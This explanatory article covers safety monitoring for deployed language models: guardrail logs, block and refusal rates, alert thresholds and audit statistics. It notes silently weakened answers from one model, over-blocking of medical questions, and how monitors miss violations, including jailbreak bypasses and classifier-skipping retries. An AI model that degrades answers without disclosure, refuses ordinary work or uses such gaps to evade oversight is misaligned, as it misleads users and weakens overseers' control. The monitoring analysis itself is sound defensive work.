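# Monitoring dashboards for LLM safety: blocked requests, escalations, judge disagreements and the privacy of prompt logs

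## What a safety dashboard counts and where its records come from

A safety dashboard for a large language model shows counts and charts of what the model's safeguards did with live traffic, such as how many requests a filter stopped, how many conversations went to a human reviewer and how many accounts lost access. A company that offers a model to the public usually adds guardrails, which are filters outside the model that check prompts, answers and calls to outside tools and can allow, change or block them. A judge, itself a language model, grades conversations against the company's written usage policy, usually after the fact. Human reviewers handle the cases the software leaves unresolved. The guardrails, judge and reviewers all have their decisions logged, and the dashboard's figures are totals of those records.

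Ordinary software monitoring cannot replace a safety dashboard, because a filter can run quickly and still make wrong decisions. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes the guardrail that Uber runs around its customer-facing AI agents. Uber logs every decision because guardrail failures are often semantic, and charts of server health do not reveal them.

Nobody has settled what such a dashboard should contain. The best survey of the problem comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published as NIST AI 800-4, sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring:

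- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: how do people interact with the system, and is it transparent to them?
- security: where is the system open to attack and misuse?
- compliance: does the system follow laws, standards and guidelines?
- large-scale impacts: does the system promote human flourishing?

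A safety dashboard draws on at least four of these. Attacks belong to security, the delay that a filter adds is operational, and a check that the filter still works concerns functionality. Breaches of a company's terms of service fall under compliance, where Rao and colleagues list "minimal tracking" as a gap. One workshop participant told them, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others complained of missing standards and of too few correctly labelled examples to measure against. The evidence is qualitative. The organisers worked from notes, not recordings, and they counted how often a topic came up, so the report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult and a poor one to how many companies do what. (It puts total attendance at over 250, though its figures for the three sessions add up to 216.)

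### One request, six records

A hypothetical service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are violations, meaning that they break the written usage policy. A user of a writing app built on the service asks for a text message that pretends to be from a bank and asks the recipient to confirm a card number. This request can leave a record at six points.

| Step | What the record holds | Power over the answer |
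|---|---|---|
| Input check | time, account identifier, policy version, score, decision, latency | can stop the request before the model runs |
| Model | model version, length of the answer, reason it ended | can decline in its own words |
| Output check | the same fields as the input check, for the answer | can stop the answer, sometimes partway |
| Judge | grade, policy category, judge version | none; marks the conversation afterwards |
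| Human reviewer | label confirmed or corrected, times of opening and closing | none over this answer |
| Account action | warning, restriction or suspension, and the reason | stops later requests |

Suppose the input check gives the request a fraud score of 0.62, and the service flags anything above 0.5 and blocks anything above 0.8. The request goes through with a flag. If the number of blocked requests doubles overnight, the policy version in the record helps an analyst tell whether the cause was a change in the rules or in users' behavior. Uber's log has much the same fields, but its classifier outputs a single token, allow or block, so there is no score showing whether a request only just passed.

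Users have to wait while the input and output checks run, which limits how good the checks can be. Uber wants 90% of guardrail calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Pal and colleagues report that in Uber's selection tests, the classifier it deployed let through 15% of generic attack prompts, while a rival let through 7%. The rival was slower, with a median of 150 milliseconds against 95, and it also blocked more legitimate requests.

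A judge has no such deadline, so it can be a larger model and process the whole conversation overnight. At Uber, the judge receives the interaction and the agent's rules but not the guardrail's decision, so that decision cannot influence its verdict. By the time the judge runs, the scam message has already reached the user, so the judge can only flag the conversation for someone to review.

Some logs contain a seventh record, the decisions of a shadow policy. This is a new version of a guardrail that a company tests on live traffic before it replaces the current one, scoring requests without acting on them. The log then holds two decisions for one request, but only one took effect, so a total that includes both can count blocks that never happened.

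### Flag, block, refusal, escalation, incident

The scam request illustrates all five terms. Its score of 0.62 produces a flag, a mark that leaves the answer unchanged. A score of 0.85 would have produced a block, a guardrail's decision to stop a request or answer. If the model itself replies that it will not write the message, that is a refusal. When the judge grades the conversation as fraud and passes it to a specialist, that is an escalation, a move to a slower or more senior check. The case becomes an incident only if an investigation confirms that harm occurred or that a safeguard failed seriously, for example by finding that the account's owner sent the message to thousands of bank customers. "Incident" is the least settled term in practice. Rao and colleagues cite work describing "AI incident" as a relatively new term without a clear definition, so two companies' incident counts may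 not be comparable.

Vendors' labels often don't match these categories. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for companies that build on its Claude models, explains that when a safety classifier declines a request, the software receives a normal, successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and, usually, a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio". Despite the label, this is a block, because the classifier made the decision. A builder who watches only for error codes will miss it. Refusals by the model itself are harder to count, because they arrive as ordinary text that a person or program has to read to recognise them.

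Microsoft's Azure cloud has separate metrics for flagged and blocked calls. "Harmful Volume Detected" counts calls that the content filter judged harmful, whether it blocked them or only annotated them, and "Blocked Volume" counts the calls it blocked. Subtracting the second from the first gives the number of calls that the filter flagged but let through. Microsoft's reference page also lists an older metric, "Blocked Calls", which counts calls blocked for exceeding a rate or quota limit, not for their content. Microsoft advises against using it for this service.

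Services can reject more requests for technical reasons than for safety. Uber's guardrail rejects prompts above a length limit before examining them, and these make up 2.1% of production traffic. At that rate, the invented service would reject 210,000 requests a day for length, about nineteen times as many as its filter blocks for content.

### Messages, conversations, accounts

A percentage on a dashboard depends on its denominator, such as users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a rare publication that reports both rates. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. One worrying message is enough to count a user, while that user's other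 messages add to the message total and lower the message rate. For suicide, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the definitions also differ, because the user figure covers only explicit indicators and the message figure includes implicit ones. OpenAI describes all of these as initial estimates that may change materially.

The violation rate per message doesn't show how many accounts are responsible. Suppose the invented service has a million active accounts. Its 1,000 daily violations might come from one account running a script or from 1,000 accounts that each committed one violation. These cases call for different responses, but the message rate is 0.01% in both. The account rate is 0.0001% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

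Conversations are a separate unit from messages, and grouping bad messages by conversation doesn't give a reliable count of the conversations that break the rules. OpenAI notes that signals of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary exchanges. A conversation can therefore break the rules even if a filter that checks one message at a time would pass every message in it.

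Some metrics count units smaller than a message. *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics*, a documentation page for the model service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes metrics that count guardrail invocations and split them into input and output, so a request that goes through both checks can count twice. Anthropic lets developers automatically retry a blocked request on a second model. One request then contains two attempts and one block, although the user got an answer. For about an hour after that, further turns of the same conversation usually go straight to the second model and bypass the first model's classifiers, so ten turns on a forbidden subject may add one block to the total instead of ten.

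### Four rates

Whatever the unit, four rates describe how a check performs. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is in violation. Recall is the share of violations that the check catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it wrongly flags or blocks. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are violations. The invented service's filter catches 90% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else, which gives the following day's work:

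| | Violations | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Let through | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Prevalence is 1,000 in 10 million, or 0.01%. Recall is 900 out of 1,000. Precision is 900 out of 10,899, or about 8%, so about eleven in twelve blocks hit someone who had done nothing wrong. The filter isn't bad, but violations are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless requests produces more wrong blocks than correct ones. OpenAI compares this to medical testing: if a disease affects one person in 10,000, the same prevalence as here, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

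The relation is exact:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

With these numbers, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. Prevalence has just as strong an effect, but the company does not control it. If 1% of traffic were in violation, the same filter would have 90% precision.

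This is why precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision on live traffic. On the benchmark that Pal and colleagues built, their best configuration reached a precision of 96.3%, with a recall of 95.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.6%. About half of the test messages deserved a block. On the invented service's traffic, a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate would block some 360,000 harmless requests a day and catch 953 violations, a precision of about 0.3%. The problem is less severe for Uber itself, because its guardrail also blocks harmless requests that are off-topic for the agent, which are presumably far more common than attacks, and the company reports a false-block rate below 1% in production.

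Violations are even rarer among the requests the filter lets through. A judge grading those requests is looking for 100 violations in almost 10 million, or one in 100,000. With the same error rates as the filter, it would find 90 of them and wrongly flag nearly 10,000 other requests, for a precision of 0.9%.

A live dashboard shows only the right-hand column of the table. The log records that the filter blocked 10,899 requests and passed the rest. The table can also divide each row into violations and harmless requests because the service is invented. Pal and colleagues therefore use block rates, and disagreements between a shadow policy and the active one, to identify cases worth investigating. To measure error rates, they require examples with known labels or samples that someone has judged independently, because the share of traffic blocked can change without the filter getting better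 or worse.

### Who holds which records

Up to three companies can be involved in producing one answer: the developer that trained the model, the cloud host that runs it, and the company that built the app. Sometimes one company fills two of these roles.

The builder mostly gets totals. On Azure, Microsoft shows customers the number and share of blocked requests, their distribution by category and severity, and a measure of potentially abusive users. AWS breaks down guardrail interventions by policy type and guardrail version. Builders can often get the text as well. Elastic, which sells log-analysis software, says in its *Amazon Bedrock* documentation that customers who switch on invocation logging can collect full requests and responses from their own AWS accounts. The builder also knows its users, which the other two may not.

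The host has flagged material from many customers. Authorised Microsoft employees may read prompts flagged by its systems and confirm or correct the classification, unless the company has approved the customer for modified abuse monitoring. The host can act on what they find, but sometimes only with broad measures. In a case on its public support forum, Microsoft told a customer that its abuse detection had temporarily blocked the customer's entire Azure OpenAI resource, and that the customer had to request a review because no configuration change would lift the block.

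A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have the least information about its use. Rao and colleagues quote earlier research finding that developers, hosts and providers each have "only partial information", and that a developer does not learn how its model is used unless a deployer monitors this and tells them. They also list fragmented logging as a barrier, since even a single company's records may sit in separate systems. For the scam message, the app's owner could look up the user's history, while the host might hold the filter's score and know the app only as one customer. If the app sends all its traffic without user identifiers, an analyst at the host who finds forty such requests cannot tell from the log how many people wrote them.

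## Blocked-request rate

Whoever holds a guardrail's log can calculate its blocked-request rate, the share of requests that the guardrail stops. The calculation needs only two totals, and nobody has to read a conversation or judge whether a block was right. As a result, the rate mixes correct blocks with wrong ones:

blocked share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

The first term covers violations the filter catches, and the second covers harmless requests it blocks by mistake. On a normal day at the invented service, the first term is 0.009% of traffic and the second is about 0.1%, for a total of 0.109%, or 10,899 blocks.

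### Four days at the invented service

The table compares a normal day with three days on which one thing changes. Traffic stays at 10 million requests throughout.

| Day | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | All blocks | Change | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 | | 100 |
| Recall falls from 90% to 50% | 500 | 9,999 | 10,499 | −3.7% | 500 |
| Violations double to 2,000 | 1,800 | 9,998 | 11,798 | +8.2% | 200 |
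| False-positive rate doubles to 0.2% | 900 | 19,998 | 20,898 | +91.7% | 100 |

When recall falls, the number of blocks drops by less than 4%, even though five times as many violations get through as usual. Doubling the false-positive rate nearly doubles the number of blocks without causing the filter to miss any more violations. Because harmless requests far outnumber the 1,000 daily violations, a change of one percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the number of blocks by almost 100,000 a day, compared with 10 for the same change in recall. A filter that caught no violations would still block 9,999 harmless requests a day, only 8% below the normal total of blocks.

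Two changes can also cancel out. Suppose attackers find a wording that cuts recall to 45% and share it, so that violations double. The filter then catches 900 of the 2,000 violations, the same number it catches on a normal day. Total blocks come to 10,898, one fewer than usual, while 1,100 violations get through instead of 100.

The rate is more useful for estimating how often the filter wrongly blocks ordinary users. Wrong blocks can't outnumber all blocks, so a blocked share of 0.109% means that the false-positive rate is at most about 0.109%, close to the true 0.1%. The blocked share doesn't limit recall in this way, because any recall from zero to 100% could produce 10,899 blocks, given a false-positive rate somewhere between 0.099% and 0.109%. A company has to measure recall another way, for example with test prompts whose correct decision it already knows.

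### Anthropic's published rates

Anthropic has published figures for several generations of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that the company trained on examples a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The filters were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

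A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the block rate (the paper calls blocks "refusals") by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. That is about 19 conversations, so few that the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. A filter with a low overall block rate can still block many harmless questions in one subject. This one had a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA.

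The overall block rate also depends partly on the thresholds a company chooses. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and picked the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives on public prompt datasets below set limits. A low published block rate may simply reflect a strict limit on false positives.

The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), works in two stages to save compute. A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, screens every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran this system as a shadow policy on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage,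 and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At the invented service, those shares would mean 550,000 second-stage checks and 5,000 blocks a day. If a dashboard labelled both totals "flagged", a reader could mistake one for the other, though they differ by a factor of 110.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, which probably overstates the improvement. The earlier figure counted extra refusals in a sample of conversations, while the new one is based on queries, and the two filters covered different material. In the new paper's comparison, a system of the older design blocked 0.073% of production traffic, so the fall to 0.05% is about a third.

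The same comparison can be used to check whether systems that block more are harder to break. Testers tried to find attacks that got a system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Production traffic blocked | Successful attacks | Attempts | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output filters | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
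| One filter that reads the answer together with the prompt | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production system with the probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The system that blocked the most traffic was the easiest to break, and the hardest to break blocked more traffic than two of the others did. Only 21 attacks succeeded, too few to rank the three newer designs with confidence. Still, nothing in the table suggests that a buyer could identify the strongest filter by its block rate.

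For Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The trade publication SecurityBrief US quoted a security practitioner who mistook this for a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. The figure also includes correct triggers, and it counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and triggers occurred at random, a rate of 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The practitioner also reported far more triggers on legitimate security prompts than the firm had expected from the figure. That is plausible even if the average is right, since a security firm sends the kind of prompt that the filter is designed to detect.

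Block rates on medical questions are similarly uneven. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 on eight sets of medical and biological questions. The model declined 17.4% of MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 declined at most 0.4% of the questions on any of the four text-only sets. Most of the blocked MedQA questions were not especially hard. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, by declining or answering wrongly, and the three other models all answered 215 of them correctly.

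These blocks occurred because Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model while the company worked on a narrower filter. A medical student's blocked exam question is therefore a false positive if the standard is whether the request was harmless, but not if the standard is whether the filter worked as Anthropic intended.

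### Splitting the rate

A blocked-request rate for the whole service can hide a failure in a small part of it, so dashboards should split the rate by customer, language, product, policy and guardrail version.

Splitting the count of blocked requests by customer makes a drop in recall easier to see where violations are common. Suppose one app sends the invented service 20,000 requests a day, of which 200 are violations. The filter normally blocks about 200 of the app's requests, 180 of them correctly. If recall falls to 50%, it blocks about 120. That is a 40% drop for the app, which is easy to see on a chart, but only a 0.7% drop in the service's total.

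Language matters because a filter can fail in one language and work in the others. If 2% of the invented service's traffic is in Polish, the filter should block about 218 Polish requests a day. If an update stopped the filter from blocking anything in Polish, the total would fall by 2%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation, but a separate line for Polish would drop to zero.

Splitting the blocked-request rate by product and policy makes wrong blocks easier to spot. If a biology filter stops most of a medical app's traffic, the service-wide average hardly changes, but the problem is obvious in a chart of biology blocks for that app.

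The breakdown should include the guardrail version because companies often change their filters. Anthropic announced three changes to the filters of its Fable models in about two months. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic retrained a classifier in response. The new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Correct and mistaken blocks would have risen together, and a single total could not have shown how much of the rise was an improvement.

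The next two changes lowered the rate. In August, a new biology classifier cut the number of requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a 60% reduction for the next model's cybersecurity filter. It describes the reduction in one passage as 60% fewer false positives, and in another as around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The second figure would include correct interventions.

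The difference matters because Anthropic changed the rules at the same time as the filter. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, which the previous filter blocked. Because some requests that used to count as correct blocks are now allowed, the number of blocks would have fallen even if the classifier's accuracy had stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 60% comes from the new rule. In the Fable 5.1 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic adds that the model's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

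A vertical line on the dashboard at each release, labelled with the version and any policy change, is usually enough to keep analysts from mistaking a jump in blocked requests caused by the release for a wave of attacks. When two versions run side by side, their rates are comparable only if they receive the same kind of traffic.

### Refusals, errors and skipped checks

Model refusals belong in a separate count from blocks, because the two can replace each other. If a developer retrains a model to decline more scam requests, the output check has fewer harmful answers to stop, so blocks fall even though the service is no less safe.

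The simplest way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a manual check of 67 answers that a phrase filter had marked as refusals in a bias test. Of these, 63 were real refusals, a precision of 94%. The other four were long, substantive answers that happened to contain the phrase partway through. The 54 answers with the phrase at the start were all refusals, so counting only those would have removed the four mistakes but lost nine real refusals. The check covered only marked answers, so it gives no estimate of how many refusals the filter missed. All the confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1, and other models may phrase theirs differently.

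The way a company counts refusals can greatly change its other figures. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which language models were asked to screen genetic sequences for danger and sometimes refused. Claude Opus 4.8 refused for 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of harmless ones. The share of dangerous sequences that the models appeared to catch differed by a factor of about ten depending on whether refusals were left out or counted as correct warnings. Neither choice is clearly right, because the refusals were plainly related to danger but don't prove that the model examined the sequence. A company can avoid the choice by reporting refusals on a separate line.

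Okonkwo and colleagues put blocks and refusals in one category, counting a response as a refusal if Anthropic's software reported one or if the text matched a list of phrases. Their records still allow some separation. Of 305 declined questions in one set, 266 got empty responses, which suggests that a filter stopped them before the model began to answer. The other 39 responses contained substantial clinical reasoning, so a filter probably stopped them partway. A dashboard with separate counts for the input and output checks would show directly how many requests were stopped at each stage.

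The blocked-request rate does not count interventions that change an answer instead of blocking or refusing the request. Fortune (2026) reported that, at its launch, Fable 5 would sometimes give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At the invented service, that would be 3,000 requests a day, more than a quarter of the number of blocks.

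Some requests also reach the model without any filter checking them. According to *Set up guards*, Grafana's documentation for a current monitoring product, the application waits up to five seconds for the guard's decision. If the guard call fails, the application sends the request to the model anyway, which engineers call failing open. A builder can change the setting so that the application fails closed and rejects the request.

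Suppose the invented service loses its filter for three hours and fails open, with traffic spread evenly over the day. About 1.25 million requests go through unchecked, including about 125 violations, and the day's blocks fall to about 9,540. If the dashboard divides blocks by all requests, the rate drops to 0.095%. If it divides them by the requests that the filter checked, the rate stays at 0.109% and the day looks normal. If the service instead fails closed during the same outage and counts the rejected requests as blocks, the day's blocks rise to about 1.26 million.

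The remedy is to put every request into exactly one category, such as allowed, changed, blocked, error, timeout or not checked, and to check that the categories add up to total traffic. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule when comparing software for business applications, requiring that an empty result, an unavailable service and a success remain distinguishable. The application itself has to count the unchecked requests, because a filter can't log a request that never reached it.

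### What current products display

Products for builders mostly show what the guardrail did. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway between applications and models, shows three totals at the top of its guardrail page: requests evaluated, requests changed (for example, by removing personal data), and requests "flagged", which means blocked. Customers can group the figures by guardrail, user, team or account. A separate category, "audit_mode_blocked", covers requests that shadow policies would have blocked.

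TrueFoundry says the page helps customers see whether their guardrails are catching harmful content without being too aggressive. The arithmetic above supports only the part about aggressiveness. A very high block rate suggests an aggressive filter, and TrueFoundry sensibly warns that a guardrail with no blocks may be set up wrongly. When the block rate is between those extremes, the page can't show how much harmful content gets through.

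Grafana displays each guard's matches, denials, warnings and redactions over the past 24 hours, with links to up to 100 recent decisions. It also exports the rates of allowed and denied requests, the number of evaluations per rule, and the delay the guards add. Reading the linked conversations is the quickest way to find out whether a sudden rise comes from attacks or mistakes. Guard checks are off by default in Grafana's developer software, so these counts exclude applications whose developers never turned them on.

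Elastic's ready-made dashboard charts AWS's breakdowns of guardrail interventions. Elastic also suggests setting an alert for when the guardrail's average delay passes 500 milliseconds, which would reveal a slow filter but not an inaccurate one.

Elastic also suggests a target that 99.5% of answers should pass a grounding check, meaning that they agree with a reference text. The formula counts an answer as good if the guardrail found no violation or if the record contains no verdict. A guardrail that stopped detecting ungrounded answers would therefore score 100%, and so would one that ran but failed to record its verdicts. The target is useful for monitoring answer quality as long as the guardrail works, but it can't show whether the guardrail works.

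### Alerts

Many alerting rules use a fixed multiple, such as a warning when blocks reach twice the baseline. At the invented service that threshold is 21,798 blocks a day. None of the four days in the first table reaches it, including the day with twice as many wrong blocks, which has 20,898. Violations alone would have to rise about thirteenfold to trigger the rule. A fall in recall can't trigger it, because missed violations lower the number of blocks. A lower limit at half the baseline wouldn't catch a fall in recall either, since a filter with no recall still blocks 9,999 requests a day, far above the limit of about 5,450.

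An analyst should compare 3 p.m. on a Tuesday with the same hour on earlier Tuesdays, which gives 168 baselines, one for each hour of the week. This accounts for changes in traffic over the working day and in the mix of users, with more programmers on weekday afternoons and perhaps more teenagers at weekends. Hourly figures are good for catching a sudden fault, such as an outage or a faulty update, but they are too noisy to show small changes. The invented service blocks about 450 requests in an average hour, and chance alone moves that number by about 20, which is more than the drop of 17 caused by a fall in recall to 50%.

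A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, plots each new count against such a baseline and raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations away. If blocks were independent events, the standard deviation of the daily total would be about 104, the square root of 10,899, and the drop to 10,499 would fall outside the limits. Real traffic varies more, because news, holidays and product launches change what people ask. If the standard deviation is 300 even after adjusting for weekday, the limits are 9,999 and 11,799.

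With these limits, the chart detects the doubled false-positive rate at once. The other two changes stay within the limits, although doubled violations bring the expected count within one block of the upper limit. If the filter stopped catching any violations, the expected count would be exactly at the lower limit, and the chart would have only an even chance of raising an alarm on any given day. The chart would take about three weeks on average to detect the fall in recall to 50%.

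A cumulative-sum test is faster, because it adds up small shortfalls from one day to the next. Each day, the analyst subtracts the actual count from the expected 10,899 and then takes off an allowance for ordinary variation, here 200, which is half the drop that the test should detect. The result goes into a running total. If the total would become negative, the analyst resets it to zero. An alarm follows when it reaches 1,200, or four standard deviations. Six days after recall has fallen to 50%, the record might look like this:

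| Day | Blocks | Shortfall | After allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,590 | 309 | 109 | 109 |
| 2 | 10,930 | −31 | −231 | 0 |
| 3 | 10,240 | 659 | 459 | 459 |
| 4 | 10,810 | 89 | −111 | 348 |
| 5 | 10,350 | 549 | 349 | 697 |
| 6 | 10,060 | 839 | 639 | 1,336 |

No single day falls below the control chart's lower limit, but the running total passes 1,200 on the sixth day. With these settings, the test takes six to seven days on average to detect the failure. It would raise a false alarm about once every three years if the daily variations are independent and normally distributed. A second running total, for counts above the baseline, would detect the doubled violations in about two days.

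Splitting the data causes more false alarms. With 10 policies and 20 languages there are 200 series, and applying a three-standard-deviation rule to each of them every day would produce a false alarm roughly every other day. Many of the series would also have too few blocks for the rule to work well. Teams can widen the limits, or keep strict limits only for the series that matter most.

In those six days, the invented service's broken filter lets through about 3,000 violations instead of the usual 600. The alarm also doesn't identify the cause, because a fall in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.096% would produce the same 400 missing blocks. If the software recalculates the baseline every few weeks from recent data, a lasting fall that goes unnoticed at first becomes part of the baseline, and the test will never detect it.

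## Missed violations: audits, test prompts and prevalence estimates

The count of blocked requests does not include violations that the filter misses. On a normal day, the invented service's filter misses 100 violations, and the log lists them as allowed requests alongside 9,989,001 harmless ones. The company can look for them by auditing allowed requests, or it can test the filter with requests that it already knows should be blocked or allowed.

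### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers read a random sample of allowed requests and count the violations. About one allowed request in 100,000 is a violation, so a sample of 10,000 contains 0.1 violations on average, and about nine in ten audits find none.

An audit that finds no violations still puts an upper limit on how common they are. If a share p of allowed requests are violations, a random sample of n requests contains none with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper limit and call this the rule of three. If a system allows 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are violations, an audit of 10,000 requests that finds none gives a limit of 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 missed violations a day, which is thirty times the true number.

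This leaves recall almost unknown. Correct blocks are easy to estimate because about one block in twelve is a violation. By reading 1,000 random blocks, reviewers can estimate that roughly 900 blocks a day are correct, give or take 190. But the number of missed violations could be anywhere from 0 to 3,000 a day, so recall could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. If recall fell to 50%, six audits in ten would still find no missed violations.

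Finding one violation in a sample of 10,000 requests doesn't help much either, because it suggests about 1,000 missed violations a day, ten times the actual number. Reviewers would have to read 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute per request.

### Sampling by risk score

Reviewers can do better by reading more of the requests that look risky. The filter has already scored every request, so the company can sample heavily among allowed requests with high scores and lightly among the rest. It then weights each violation found by the number of requests that the sampled one stands for. Suppose the 100,000 highest-scoring allowed requests contain 90 of the 100 missed violations, and reviewers read 5,000 requests from each band:

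| Score band | Allowed requests | Missed violations | Requests read | Average finds | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Low | 9,889,101 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 1,978 |

The weighted estimate is right on average, and its standard deviation is about 147 violations a day, compared with 316 for a random audit of the same size. A random audit would need about 46,000 requests to match that precision. An inaccurate score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as every request has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

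The low band still makes the daily estimate unstable. On about 199 days in 200, reviewers find nothing there and the estimate is around 90. On the other day, they find one violation and the estimate jumps by almost 2,000. Reviewers read only 5,000 requests from the low band, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5,900 missed violations a day, which is higher than the limit from a random audit. Pooling the audits over 30 days usually lowers that limit to about 200. The company then has a fairly precise figure for the high band and a usable upper limit for everything else, but only once a month.

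*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies a continuous version of this method, rather than two bands, to content on a platform. Each item's chance of selection depends on its risk score, and the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, a standard formula from survey statistics, divides each label by the chance of drawing that item. The score affects only which items get a label, and a language model assigns the label. The paper also weights prevalence by exposure, so violating posts count for more when more people see them. This weighting matters less for a chat service, where an answer usually has one reader.

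A filter's own score may be a poor guide to its mistakes, since the filter gave every missed violation a score low enough to pass. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small probes to detect errors in existing safety classifiers. For Llama-Guard-3, on one of their two datasets, a probe that used only the classifier's confidence score recovered 22% of the unsafe items the classifier had passed, while a probe that used its internal state recovered 70%. For WildGuard, the figures were 6% and 38%. Sandoval and Topcu measured corrections, not audit samples, but the gap suggests that auditors should choose requests using a different model's score or a probe of this kind. My figure of 90 violations in the high band would be optimistic if requests were ranked by many filters' own scores.

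### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can label far more requests than people can, but it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the invented service's judge grades all 10 million requests and flags 0.11% of them. Like the blocked share, this flag rate mixes correct flags with wrong ones. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to separate them for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

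Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The numerator subtracts the flags that the judge would raise if all traffic were harmless, and the denominator adjusts for the violations it misses. With a recall of 95%, the result depends almost entirely on specificity:

| Judge's specificity | Estimated prevalence | Violations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99.88% | −0.011% | impossible |
| 99.89% | 0% | 0 |
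| 99.90% | 0.011% | 1,054 |
| 99.95% | 0.063% | 6,319 |
| 100% | 0.116% | 11,579 |

A change of 0.05 percentage points in specificity multiplies the estimate by six. Recall affects it much less. At a specificity of 99.9%, lowering recall from 95% to 80% raises the estimate only from 1,054 to 1,252.

Few companies could measure specificity this precisely. If people label 10,000 harmless requests, a judge with 99.9% specificity wrongly flags about 10 of them, but the count could easily be 4 or 16 by chance. The prevalence estimate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.07%. To get within 0.005 percentage points of the true 0.01%, the company would need about 1.7 million labelled harmless requests.

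Having people read a sample of the judge's flags takes less work. If 87 of 1,000 flagged requests are violations, precision is 8.7%, and prevalence is the flag rate times precision divided by recall, or about 0.010%, plus or minus 0.002 percentage points. This calculation requires knowing the judge's recall but not its specificity. If the judge catches only half of all violations, the estimate from the same sample rises to 0.019%. Checking recall requires searching the requests that the judge didn't flag, where violations are even rarer.

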